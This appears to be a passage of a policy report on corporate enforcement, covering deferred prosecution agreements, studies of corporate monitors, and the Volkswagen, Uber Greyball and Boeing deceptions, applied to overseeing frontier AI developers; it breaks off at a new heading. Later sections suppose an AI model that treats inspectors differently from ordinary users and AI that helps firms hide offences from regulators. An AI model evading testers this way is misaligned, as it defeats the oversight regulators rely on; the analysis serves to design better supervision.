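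Prosecutors also give discounts in cases other than bribery. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Concrete Standard of Judicial Review for Corporate Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (2025) summarises a study by Mercer University law professor Kaleb Byars of the 39 corporate DPAs signed from 2021 to 2024. Two thirds set penalties below the recommended range, in one case by 82%. Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse got large reductions despite long records of similar misconduct. Many of the agreements described the penalty calculation so poorly that Byars could not check whether the penalty was appropriate.

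Judges also go below the range, but only in about a third of cases, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*. The two groups of cases differ, though. In 2021 the average DPA or NPA brought in about $142 million and the average conviction about $11 million, so judges mostly sentence much smaller companies. Judges can also do little about a discount they dislike. An appeals court reversed a judge who had rejected a DPA with the aircraft company Fokker as too lenient.

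These discounts matter in the contest between a firm and its regulator because they help determine how much the firm pays to settle. A risk-neutral firm that ignores its legal bills and the side effects of a conviction should accept a 25% discount only if it expects at least a 75% chance of losing at trial. If AI cut that chance to 40%, the firm would hold out for a 60% discount.

The uniformity that Haugh and McCartney found suggests that prosecutors have not adjusted fines to each firm's odds of winning. Firms with strong cases may have benefited earlier, through a declination or a lower estimate of their gains, which a sample of signed agreements would not show. Prosecutors also have more room to bargain now than they did during most of the study period. Until January 2023, a firm that cooperated in a bribery case without having reported itself could get a discount of at most 25% on its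 fine. The Justice Department then raised the limit to 50%.

### Repeat offenders

Critics of DPAs usually point to the firms that keep getting them. The advocacy group Public Citizen reviewed the 535 agreements the department signed between 1992 and mid-2019. Its report *Soft on Corporate Crime* names 38 corporations that faced another federal criminal case after an agreement, 24 of which received at least one more agreement. Standard Chartered, a British bank, had four DPAs, one NPA and five extensions without ever pleading guilty.

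Those 38 corporations account for 78 of the agreements. Even if each of the remaining agreements went to a different firm, about one firm in 13 had more than one. In Shirley's narrower sample of American public companies, which includes guilty pleas, 22 firms, or roughly one in eight, had more than one settlement.

Public Citizen's count seems to conflict with the regressions in which DPA firms reoffend less, mostly because the two measure different things. The count does not give the rate at which convicted firms reoffend, so it cannot show whether convictions would have worked better. Most of the firms in it are also very large. Of the 38 corporations, 36 have appeared on the Forbes list of the 2,000 largest public companies, and half are financial firms. A bank with hundreds of thousands of employees has many chances to break the law and many regulators watching it, so it would probably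 have a long record under any kind of settlement. The regressions avoid this problem by comparing each firm with its own past. They are weak evidence on whether DPAs work, but better evidence than the count.

Public Citizen's figures on breaches are harder to explain away. The department punished companies for breaking their promise to obey the law in only seven cases, about 1% of the agreements. It extended the agreement in four and prosecuted in three. Yet 12 of the 38 repeat offenders faced a new federal criminal case before their old agreement had expired. Even Boeing escaped a conviction after its breach. The threat to revive the charge is meant to make a DPA more than a fine, but companies have had little reason to take it seriously.

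This reluctance might also help explain the regressions. A department that seldom reopens its agreements may hesitate to bring new charges against a firm it has declared reformed, and the firm's record would improve even if its conduct did not change. That would fit the fact that prosecutions fell after DPAs while violations recorded by other agencies did not. But the SEC's accounting cases fell too, so this reluctance cannot be the whole explanation.

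### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Corporate convictions were already in long-term decline, falling from 296 in fiscal year 2000 to 99 in 2018, according to the Sentencing Commission. Prosecution agreements did not simply replace convictions. Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* reports a record low in prosecutions at the end of Biden's term, although his Justice Department used agreements in only about 16% of corporate cases, compared with 24% in Trump's first term.

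Law firms publish their own totals of corporate resolutions, but these are hard to compare. For 2025, Gibson Dunn counted 74 and another firm counted 34. Much of a gap like that can come from what each firm includes. Gibson Dunn counts guilty pleas, DPAs, NPAs and public declinations. Its *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* lists 75 guilty pleas, 22 DPAs and NPAs, and two declinations in which the company gave up its gains, for a total of 99. Without the guilty pleas, the total would be 24. Some counts also cover only one part of the Justice Department, such as its Fraud Section.

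Gibson Dunn's own figures fell by about a quarter from 2024 to 2025, leaving 2025 not far below the average of 83 a year since 2022. Comparing one firm's count of 99 for 2024 with another's 34 for 2025 would therefore suggest a collapse in enforcement that may not have happened. Gibson Dunn also found that the government recovered less money than in recent years, but thought it too early to judge the new administration, since large investigations take years and always slow down when the presidency changes.

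The Justice Department's department-wide policy of March 2026 replaced separate rules in its divisions and U.S. Attorneys' Offices, as Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains. In the policy's most prominent early case, the department's National Security Division declined on June 17, 2026 to prosecute the German engineering company Bosch over exports to a Chinese company on an American trade blacklist. The goods were products and software made with equipment derived from American technology, according to the department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

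Bosch had reported the matter itself. It will pay about $40 million in civil penalties and surrendered gains, LexBlog (2026) reported. This was the National Security Division's first declination under the policy, though some accounts call it the first by any division. The policy had already produced results in fraud and bribery cases, according to Haynes Boone's *National Security Division Issues First Declination Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, got the first NPA for a firm that narrowly missed a declination.

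Neither case shows yet whether the policy deters anyone. Some evidence suggests that leniency brings in confessions. Haugh and McCartney quote an official's figures for a pilot programme on foreign bribery that began in 2016 and offered similar rewards. Firms made 30 voluntary disclosures while it ran, up from 18 in the previous 18 months. The change is in the direction the department hoped for, though more bribery could also have produced it.

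### Offences that nobody detects

Every figure above covers only offences that somebody noticed, so a drop in cases can mean either that companies are behaving better or that fewer people are looking. Shirley cites a study by Nguyen that found white-collar crime rose significantly after the FBI shifted its attention to terrorism following the attacks of September 2001. A fall in prosecutions during that period would not have shown that companies were behaving better.

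The same problem affects comparisons between firms. Shirley found that companies whose DPAs came from federal prosecutors in Manhattan, who have a reputation for aggression, later faced more prosecutions than other DPA firms. The result is fragile because only 12 agreements came from that office. If it holds, it is probably because those prosecutors kept investigating the companies, since being caught by tough prosecutors is unlikely to make a company commit more crimes.

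Suppose that 20% of firms reoffend after a settlement and the authorities catch half of them, so a researcher records a reoffending rate of 10%. If the firms then use AI to hide their offences better, and the authorities catch only a quarter, the recorded rate falls to 5% and the settlements appear to have become twice as effective. Comparing DPAs with guilty pleas would not necessarily correct the error. Companies with DPAs have on average almost three times the assets of companies that plead guilty, so they might well get better AI, which would make DPAs look more effective even if they did no more to reform companies. Regulators with good AI of their own could raise the recorded rate by finding old offences they would once have missed.

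A firm that is hard to detect also has little reason to accept the department's new offer, because it does better by keeping quiet than by reporting itself and handing over its gains. A bigger discount on the fine would not change this, because a declination (a decision not to prosecute) already removes the criminal fine. Prosecutors could make reporting more attractive only by letting the firm keep some of the money or by finding more offences themselves.

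## Studies of corporate monitors

A monitor works inside the firm and can find offences that an outside agency would miss. That makes monitors one of the few existing tools for a government that knows much less than the company it supervises.

### How a monitorship runs

*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out how the Justice Department's Criminal Division chooses monitors. The firm nominates three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Each candidate certifies that they have had no ties to the firm for two years, and the firm promises not to employ its monitor for two years after the job ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates and can ask the firm for others if they think the candidates are unqualified. They then recommend one to a committee of senior officials.

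Letting prosecutors choose a corporate monitor caused a scandal, though it is also odd to let an offender shortlist its own supervisor. *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, by Todd Haugh and the consultant Hui Chen on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes the case of Zimmer, a medical device maker under investigation for paying kickbacks to doctors. Chris Christie, the federal prosecutor in charge, took no bids and gave the monitorship to the firm of John Ashcroft, a former Attorney General and Christie's old boss. Ashcroft's firm charged a flat $750,000 a month plus $250,000 in monthly expenses, and the whole job cost Zimmer between $28 million and $52 million.

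The settlement defines the monitor's powers, which can range from giving advice to ordering changes. When the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb signed a DPA in 2005 over securities fraud, its monitor could require any step he thought necessary for compliance, as Gallo and colleagues describe. He reported to the Justice Department every quarter, and managers could read the reports only after the department had reviewed them. He also found antitrust violations unrelated to the original case, and the chief executive lost his job.

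The firm pays for the monitor and any lawyers and accountants who help. Under Galeotti's rules, each agreement must cap the team's hourly rates, and the Criminal Division approves the cost of each phase before it begins. The monitor's reports stay confidential mainly because they might reveal trade secrets. When the agreement ends, usually after two or three years, the firm's leaders certify under penalty of law that the firm has an effective compliance programme.

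### Violations during and after a monitorship

The main statistical evidence comes from Gallo and colleagues, who collected 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements between the Justice Department and listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. The researchers took their violation data from a database run by the nonprofit Good Jobs First, which covers only cases that ended in a penalty. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that had monitors with firms that signed agreements without one.

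Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random. They were about 20 percentage points less likely to impose one on a firm that had reported its own misconduct, and more likely when the penalty was large. Gallo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with several kinds of matching. The table converts their results into percentage changes in violations at monitored firms relative to unmonitored firms, with the years before the original offence ended as the baseline.

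| Comparison | Between the offence and the agreement | While the monitor was there | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −6% | −23% | −9% |
| Firms matched on size, penalty, governance and similar features | −17% | −25% | −13% |
| Firms weighted so that the two groups look alike | +1% | −27% | −2% |
| Firms whose agreements had similar wording | −4% | −18% | −2% |

In the study's main estimates, firms committed 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was there, depending on the controls used. None of the estimates for the period afterwards is statistically distinguishable from zero, so Gallo and colleagues conclude that firms return to their earlier levels of violations. But the study covered only 59 monitorships, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit that lasted.

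The monitors also may not have caused the improvement. In the comparison that matched firms on size, penalty and governance, most of the fall in violations happened before the monitor arrived. That earlier fall is only weakly significant, and it is small or absent in the other comparisons.

Gallo and colleagues translate their percentages into 8 to 12 fewer violations per firm, from an average of 46, but those 46 cover twenty years and the average monitor stayed for 31 months. A typical firm would have about six violations in that time, so a monitor would prevent one or perhaps two. The researchers estimate that a whole monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, which comes to at least $20 million for each violation prevented. That seems like a bad bargain for routine workplace and environmental violations, which make up 62% of the total, but it could be a good one for a large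 fraud.

Recorded violations could also fall because agencies pay less attention to a firm that already has a monitor. Gallo and colleagues tested this by counting EPA inspections and found no statistically significant drop at monitored firms. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because among firms that the EPA inspected at least once, they estimate about 23% fewer inspections during the monitorship. That drop is as large as the fall in violations, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

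Gallo and colleagues think that monitors work by improving a firm's habits, and that the old habits return when the monitor leaves. They measured habits by counting words related to ethics and compliance in managers' unscripted answers on calls with investors. This score rose by about a quarter during monitorships and was slightly higher still after the monitor left, although the later estimate is less precise. A return to old habits therefore does not explain very well why violations went back up. What executives tell investors is also only a rough measure of what their employees do.

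Monitors cost about 2% of the average firm's net income directly, but they may also reduce innovation. After the monitor left, monitored firms applied for about 43% fewer patents, relative to the comparison group, and the value of their patents fell by 56%. (The article's text gives the first figure as 43 patents, but its regression implies 43%.) Both results are only weakly significant. If they are right, an AI developer could lose far more from reduced research than it pays in monitor fees.

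### No agreed measure of success

People who have taken part in monitorships also describe disappointing results. Ford (2009), at the University of British Columbia, interviewed them about the whole process, from the choice of monitor to what happened after the monitor left. Decisions at key points made monitorships much less ambitious than the government had promised, and they seemed unlikely to achieve their goals consistently.

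Haugh and Chen argue that the problem lies in the goals of monitorships, because almost nobody has defined what a successful one would be. A few years after Ashcroft's monitorship, Zimmer got a second one for bribing foreign officials, and a third when it broke the resulting agreement. Nobody can tell from these later violations whether Ashcroft's firm made a difference, because nobody measured how Zimmer's employees behaved before it arrived. Haugh and Chen want monitors to measure behaviour at the start, make a change and measure again, and to be paid for results instead of by the hour. They also propose a federal Office of Monitorships to preserve what each monitor learns, since monitors compete for work and have little reason to share their methods.

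Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, discusses the Volkswagen monitorship in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*. Volkswagen had rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, and the monitor's task went beyond technical compliance to the company culture that had allowed years of deception. The work covered governance, internal channels for reporting problems, the accountability of leaders and the company's openness.

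Martinez treats Volkswagen as a leading example of what monitors can try to do, but offers no evidence that the company's culture changed. It is hard to know what would count as evidence. A firm can rewrite its reporting procedures in a few months, and an outsider can check that it has. Finding out whether engineers would now report a cheating device may take years, and the monitor has usually left by then.

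### The retreat in 2025

In 2023 the Criminal Division told prosecutors to apply no presumption for or against monitors, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations*. Its May 2025 policy is more sceptical and requires prosecutors to consider whether the crime could recur in a way that significantly affects American interests, whether another regulator can supervise the firm, and how good the firm's compliance programme already is. Clifford Chance's *Revised Corporate Enforcement, Monitorship and Whistleblower Policies* (2025) quotes the division's reason, that "the value monitors add is often outweighed by the costs they impose".

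That may well be true for routine violations if the rough figure of $20 million per violation is about right. But Gallo and colleagues did not try to compare all the costs and benefits, and the division had no agreed measure of success on which to base its claim.

None of the 12 corporate resolutions that the Justice Department's Fraud Section reached in 2025 imposed a monitor, according to Tonolli's *Takeaways From The DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year In Review* (2026). One of them was Boeing's non-prosecution agreement. Boeing's earlier plea deal had provided for a monitor, and a dispute over how to select one was part of the reason that deal failed. The section also imposed no monitors in 2023, after imposing five in 2022, according to Mondaq's *Building Trust From Day One*.

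Ending existing monitorships early is a clearer sign of retreat. The department did this for Glencore, NatWest and Stericycle, according to Guidepost Solutions' *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*. But the evidence is mixed, because Glencore's monitor was due to leave a month later anyway and the department kept the one at TD Bank, according to Radical Compliance's *DOJ Monitorship Policy Disappears*. Guidepost, which sells monitoring services, expects monitorships in civil and merger cases to continue. In criminal cases, according to Debevoise, the department-wide policy of March 2026 rules out monitors for firms that report themselves and cooperate fully.

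The usual alternative to a monitor is for the firm to report on itself. Glencore and Austal USA switched to self-reporting when their monitorships ended in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Section Year In Review 2025* counts 39 companies with reporting duties that year; 33 reported on themselves and six had monitors. The Fraud Section had three in-house experts on compliance and monitorships to help its prosecutors oversee all 39. A firm with good AI could write long, convincing reports about its own compliance at almost no cost, and those few people would have to work out whether they were true.

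### Monitoring an AI developer

Most monitors are poorly equipped to supervise a frontier AI developer. Gallo and colleagues identified 57 of the 59 monitors in their sample and found that 72% were former prosecutors. On average they had 27 years of legal experience. Martinez notes that prosecutors and firms mostly pick lawyers even when the underlying failure was in engineering.

A former prosecutor could still do useful work at an AI developer. If the company had hidden test results from a regulator, for instance, a lawyer could interview the staff, read their messages and check that the company now followed its own disclosure rules. But this would not reveal whether a model was safe or how the developer had trained it. To check that, a monitor would need at least:

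- the models themselves, including any that the developer uses only internally, with permission to test them without their safeguards
- a way to confirm that the version under test is the one in use
- training records that show what data the developer used, what behaviour it rewarded and what it changed between versions
- the results of all the developer's safety tests, including those it abandoned or never published
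- logs of how customers and the developer's own staff use the models
- engineers and computing power to repeat some of the tests independently
- AI tools from another supplier to help read all this material
- notice before each release, because the average monitor writes a report only about once every eight months, and a developer could release several models in that time.

Galeotti's rules would make it hard to hire qualified people. Most of those who know how to train a frontier model work for one of the few companies that do it. The conflict-of-interest rule excludes anyone who has worked for the developer in the past two years, and the developer would strongly object to showing its trade secrets to a rival's engineers. The cap on hourly rates might also make it hard to match industry pay. A monitor could instead bring in one of the outside groups that already review some developers' models,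 if the group did not depend on the monitored developer for income or access.

The rules also say that a firm needs no monitor if its main regulator, American or foreign, can supervise it well enough. Prosecutors might decide that the European Commission's AI Office meets this standard for some developers. But they would first have to know whether the office can follow what happens inside a frontier developer, and they probably understand the technology less well than the office does.

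If firms behave better only while a monitor is present, one response is to keep the monitor permanently. This would cost roughly $12 million to $19 million a year at the prices Gallo and colleagues estimate, or more if the monitor included a team of AI engineers. A large developer could afford that, and it would be small compared with the damage from a serious accident.

However, the study gives only limited support for permanent monitors. The firms could be prosecuted if they broke their agreements, so the results do not show that a monitor would have the same effect without that threat. The monitors also expected to leave, whereas a permanent monitor who relies on the same company for income year after year may become reluctant to criticise it. This is one argument for using publicly paid resident inspectors instead. Longer monitorships were associated with more lasting improvements in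 the ethics score, but not with significantly fewer violations.

A better argument for permanent supervision of AI developers is that they keep replacing their models, so what a monitor has verified about one model may not be true of the next. This argument does not depend on whether firms slip back into old habits. In a bribery case, by contrast, a monitor can help a firm build a compliance department whose job stays much the same for years.

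## Case histories of firms that deceived their regulators

Prosecutors can send a monitor into a firm only after somebody has discovered an offence. Volkswagen, Uber and Boeing each hid important information from the officials who oversaw them, and court and city records describe how this was discovered. All three cases are evasion, meaning the firm broke a rule and hid the breach. None of the firms needed AI to deceive officials, although Volkswagen and Uber used software that changed its behaviour when officials were looking.

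### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, were about to take effect. Its supervisors realised that they could not build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the company. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA to sell a car, and another from the California Air Resources Board to sell it in that state. Its applications include its own test results and a description of every device that alters the emissions controls, but Volkswagen left out the device it used to cheat the tests.

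That device was software that recognised the official test. Regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected that pattern, the car ran its emissions controls properly. On the road it cut them back, and emissions sometimes reached 35 times the legal limit. In the larger engines, which Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi developed, this saved a fluid that cleans the exhaust, so the cars could have a smaller tank for it and a bigger boot.

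Volkswagen's deception lasted about nine and a half years, from May 2006 to November 2015. In May 2006 an engineer warned that the software, which came from Audi, was pure test-cheating and must not go into the American cars. That autumn other engineers objected to a supervisor, who told them to carry on and not get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail, and the engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads. They had the software check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does during a test on rollers. Volkswagen later installed the new version in customers' cars and told the owners that the update was an improvement.

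In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned of road tests by West Virginia University, which the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned. Two of the three cars tested were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit. The researchers had found a discrepancy but not its cause, so California's regulator ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Employees responded with false explanations and useless fixes for well over a year. In April 2014 a task force told a senior supervisor how large the fines per car could be if regulators found the software used to cheat emissions tests, but he and others continued to hide it.

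Volkswagen's concealment of its emissions cheating began to break down after regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models. In August 2015 supervisors approved a script that continued the concealment at a meeting with the California regulator. The next day an employee ignored the script and told the regulator that the cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later, but only for its smaller engines. When the EPA accused it in November of cheating on the larger engines too, the company denied it, but Audi admitted it 17 days later.

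Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, in addition to $15.7 billion in earlier civil settlements over the cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The total is about $34,000 for each of the roughly 585,000 cars, more than many of them cost new. The plea agreement does not estimate Volkswagen's gain, but it can hardly have been as large as this total. The threat of penalties did not deter the people in charge because they thought they would get away with the deception, or felt by 2014 that it was too late to stop.

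Volkswagen's criminal fine shows how much a defendant can gain from doubt. Prosecutors started from the losses that the fraud had caused and halved them to $8.5 billion, because both sides would have run a risk in a contested sentencing. The minimum multiplier of two raised the figure to $17.1 billion. A discount of about 20% for cooperation and a credit for the $11 billion that Volkswagen was already paying in civil cases then reduced it to roughly the final fine. If prosecutors had cut the losses by 60% instead of 50%, the same arithmetic would have left no criminal fine at all, though they might then have been less generous elsewhere. A firm whose AI made its liability look only slightly more doubtful could therefore save billions.

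A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees, most of whom lived in Germany. One of the six pleaded guilty in the United States, as did an engineer charged earlier, and German courts later convicted several others. Volkswagen accepted a monitor, created a management board position to supervise its legal and compliance work, and dismissed six employees. It also had to start testing its cars on the road with the type of portable equipment that had revealed its deception.

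### Uber's Greyball program

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without the city's permission, and officials demanded that it stop. They needed evidence to act against drivers, so they tried to collect it by booking rides themselves. They did not know that Uber had identified their accounts.

Uber used a tool called Greyball to look for signs of officials, such as a credit card that seemed to belong to a government worker or a request from near an enforcement agency's offices. Fortune (2017) explained that the tool let Uber ignore or cancel those requests or show that no cars were available. The City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (2017) reports that officials could also see ghost cars in a fake version of the app. In Portland, Uber blocked 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to officials.

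The blocking in Portland lasted from December 5 to December 19, 2014. The Portland Mercury reported that Uber refused 29 ride requests in that time, 26 of them from the same account. So someone working for the city kept trying without finding out what was wrong. A refused ride is a poor clue, because ordinary customers sometimes can't get a car either.

Uber's Greyball program stayed secret for more than two years, until The New York Times revealed on March 3, 2017, that the company had "for years engaged in a worldwide program to deceive the authorities". Current and former employees had described the program to the newspaper and given it documents. Portland then investigated, and its audit confirmed the press account, according to The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017).

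Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017) reports that the city decided not to penalise Uber. The commissioner in charge said that investigators had found no evidence that Uber was still using Greyball there. Stopping was not much of a reform, since the audit found no sign of the tool after April 2015, when Uber began operating legally and had much less to hide. Nobody has published an estimate of what Uber gained. Two weeks of fares in one city can't have been worth much, but being hard to stop might have helped Uber negotiate with the city.

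In Becker's terms, F was zero in Portland, so better detection alone would not have deterred Uber.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and made its nose pitch up during a particular sharp turn at high speed. Boeing corrected this with MCAS, a part of the flight controls that automatically pushed the nose down. At first MCAS could switch on only during that turn. Boeing later allowed it to switch on at nearly any speed the plane flew, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing.

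At the Federal Aviation Administration, one group checks whether a plane is airworthy and another decides how much training its pilots need. The training group still believed that MCAS, a flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX, worked only in high-speed turns, though Boeing had extended it to lower speeds. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing quotes the message.

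Neither man corrected the mistake. A week later the chief pilot asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report on the plane, saying it operated only outside normal flight. The group agreed. Its report, published in July 2017, required only a few hours of training on a computer or tablet. Simulator sessions would have cost airlines much more and made a rival's new plane more attractive. The colleague had written in 2014 that "nothing can jepordize" the cheaper training level.

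The concealment lasted about two years. The training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The colleague, who by then was chief pilot, told an FAA employee that he hadn't known this either. In March 2019 a second plane crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the United States grounded the 737 MAX three days later. Prosecutors said Boeing's response frustrated their work for the first six months of the criminal investigation.

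The 2021 agreement fined Boeing $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors thought it had saved. They took the figure from Boeing's own assessment of what simulator training would have cost. By Becker's condition, a fine equal to the gain was too little to deter. Boeing also had to pay $500 million to the victims' families and $1.77 billion to airlines, minus whatever it had already paid them.

Prosecutors calculated Volkswagen's fine from the losses its fraud had caused, but Boeing's from what the company had saved. Using the airlines' $1.77 billion in losses would have made Boeing's minimum fine about seven times as large. One argument for the lower figure is that the sentencing guidelines count only losses that a firm caused at least recklessly, and the airlines lost money because regulators grounded the plane after the crashes.

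Boeing created a board committee on safety and made all its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the business units. Prosecutors decided that the company did not need a monitor, partly because they found that only two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and that senior managers had not helped them.

That decision looked worse in 2024. In January, days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department said Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives some of the reasons. Boeing's workers "stamp" a record when they finish a job, and the company relies on those records when it certifies to the FAA that a plane is airworthy. Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping. It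 responded with training but did not properly test whether the training worked, and in April 2024 it told prosecutors about false stamps at its South Carolina factory.

After the judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024, he ordered a trial, but the non-prosecution agreement of May 2025 came first. It raised the total fine to $487.2 million, which is twice the estimated gain and, according to the department, the most the law allowed. Boeing had already paid half of that in 2021. The $1.1 billion in the new deal therefore consisted of:

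- $243.6 million in new fines
- $444.5 million for the victims' families
- at least $455 million that Boeing had to spend on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes, counting money it had spent since July 2024.

An independent consultant has to assess Boeing's progress over two years.

The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' appeal in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), holding that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It also refused to consider their complaint about the 2021 agreement, on the ground that the agreement had stopped binding anyone once Boeing broke it. Boeing's breach therefore shielded the 2021 agreement from review. The families called this a "mootness" loophole and asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing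 Deal*). The court declined in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

No one has been convicted of the deception. In 2022, a jury acquitted the former chief pilot, the only person prosecutors charged. Private lawsuits have had more success. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports a $29 million award to the family of an engineer who died in the crash in Ethiopia.

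### Who broke the cases

| Firm | How long it lasted | What exposed it | Sanction compared with gain | Individuals convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | About nine and a half years | Road tests by a university, then questions from California's regulator and an employee's admission | About $20 billion in penalties and settlements; gain not published | Yes, in the United States and Germany |
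| Uber, in Portland | Two weeks of use, secret for over two years | Employees who talked to a newspaper | No penalty; gain unknown | None |
| Boeing | About two years | A fatal crash | $487 million in fines, twice the estimated gain, plus compensation | None |

The regulator did not raise the alarm in any of these cases. But California's regulator did more to uncover Volkswagen's deception than the table suggests. The university could not explain its own results, and one of Volkswagen's excuses might have worked if the regulator's engineers had not kept rejecting false explanations.

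California could also refuse to certify Volkswagen's new models. Creating doubt could protect the cars Volkswagen had already sold, but to get new ones certified it had to satisfy the regulator. Singh and colleagues' licensing scheme shifts the burden of proof in the same way. The certification system had approved cars built to cheat the test for years, so the power to refuse helped only once the regulator had stopped trusting the laboratory test. And in March 2015, when California asked about the larger engines, Audi falsely assured it that they did not have the problem, and the regulator approved them the next day.

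Insiders have a mixed record of exposing deception. Employees exposed Greyball, but the Volkswagen engineers who objected in 2006 complained only to their supervisors. The plea agreement mentions no one telling American regulators until August 2015, when road tests had already made the cheating hard to hide. Even then, about 40 people at Volkswagen and Audi helped to cover it up by deleting thousands of files after a company lawyer hinted that an order to preserve documents was coming. The company later recovered many of the files. Rewards for whistleblowers might have changed some of these employees' decisions.

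The FAA had less excuse than the other regulators, because it already had the information. Other Boeing employees had told its airworthiness group that MCAS now worked at low speeds, but nobody passed this on to the training group. The FAA could have caught the deception by comparing what Boeing had told the two groups, without matching the expertise of Boeing's engineers. A fairly simple search tool could help with that comparison today.

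### Deceptions that nobody discovered

These three cases cannot show how often such deceptions are discovered, because the public hears only about the ones that are. The cases would look the same whether nine in ten deceptions were discovered or one in a hundred.

The durations are misleading for a similar reason. A deception that began twenty years ago and is still undetected does not appear in any court record, so the recorded ones are probably shorter than average. The cases may also make regulators look less capable than they are. When an inspector catches a firm in its first month of cheating, the firm pays a modest fine and few people write about it. Famous cases tend to be the ones the regulator missed, so it is not surprising that outsiders exposed them.

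Chance also played a large part in exposing these deceptions. West Virginia University tested only three cars. If the Lion Air plane had landed safely, the training group might never have learned about MCAS. Other deceptions have therefore probably succeeded, but these cases don't show how many.

Case histories cannot provide even a rough estimate of the detection rate, but a regulator could get one by testing products at random. Suppose it road-tests 200 randomly chosen car models and finds cheating in 10, 2 of which ordinary enforcement had already caught. The detection rate is then about 20%, as long as the road test catches every cheat. This estimate would be rough because the sample contains so few cheats.

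### What a firm with AI could still not hide

Volkswagen's deception involved engineers in several departments and at an outside engineering company. If AI agents could write the cheating software and draft the answers to regulators, far fewer people would have to know. If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that somebody talks is about 33% a year with 40 people and about 2% with two.

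Volkswagen's emissions fraud stayed secret from late 2006 until August 2015. If 40 employees had known throughout, and each had a 1% chance of talking each year, there was only about a 3% chance that the secret would last that long. Either fewer people knew for most of that time, or each was less likely to talk. The Boeing case involved just two people, and neither told the FAA. So firms could already keep the number of insiders small without AI, and AI would let them do it for more complicated frauds.

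If fewer people are involved, there could also be less evidence of intent. Some of the most damaging evidence against Volkswagen and Boeing came from messages between colleagues. A manager who instructs an AI system also leaves a record, perhaps a more complete one, but the firm controls that record and may decide not to keep it. Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected to writing cheating software. The cases don't show whether an AI system would object too, or report it to anyone.

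Outside testing should hold up better if the tester can use the product as an ordinary customer does. Volkswagen's software could detect the official test but not researchers driving on a public road. An AI model that runs on the developer's computers is more like Uber's app, because the developer can see which account each request comes from and could treat an inspector differently. Uber's Greyball tool was right about 16 of 17 accounts using fairly crude signs, and a firm with better AI could probably pick out testers who hid more carefully.

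Inspectors could respond by comparing their results with what real customers get. In December 2014, a city official who saw no available cars in Uber's app while a passer-by booked one would have had good reason to suspect the company. To check an AI model this way, inspectors would have to collect records from many willing users whom the developer has no reason to single out. This method would not catch a model that behaves well with all customers and badly only inside the company.

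Accidents are hard for any firm to conceal, even with AI. But somebody has to trace the harm to its cause. Investigators could do this for a crashed plane, whereas Volkswagen's cars had polluted the air for years before anyone measured their emissions on the road. Waiting for harm also means that people get hurt before regulators find out.

A regulator can use its power to refuse approval even when the firm outmatches it and no employee comes forward. Volkswagen offered California's engineers many explanations, but it could not sell its 2016 models without their approval. Regulators lack this power where the law lets firms release products without asking first.

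## Case histories of long legal fights with dominant technology firms

When a firm can sell its products without asking permission, the authorities usually have to go to court to change what it does. Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta), Google and Apple have each spent years in such disputes. Unlike Volkswagen, they fought mostly over conduct their opponents already knew about, so their cases show what happens after detection. Apple's opponent was a private rival, the games company Epic.

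### Microsoft and the tax agency

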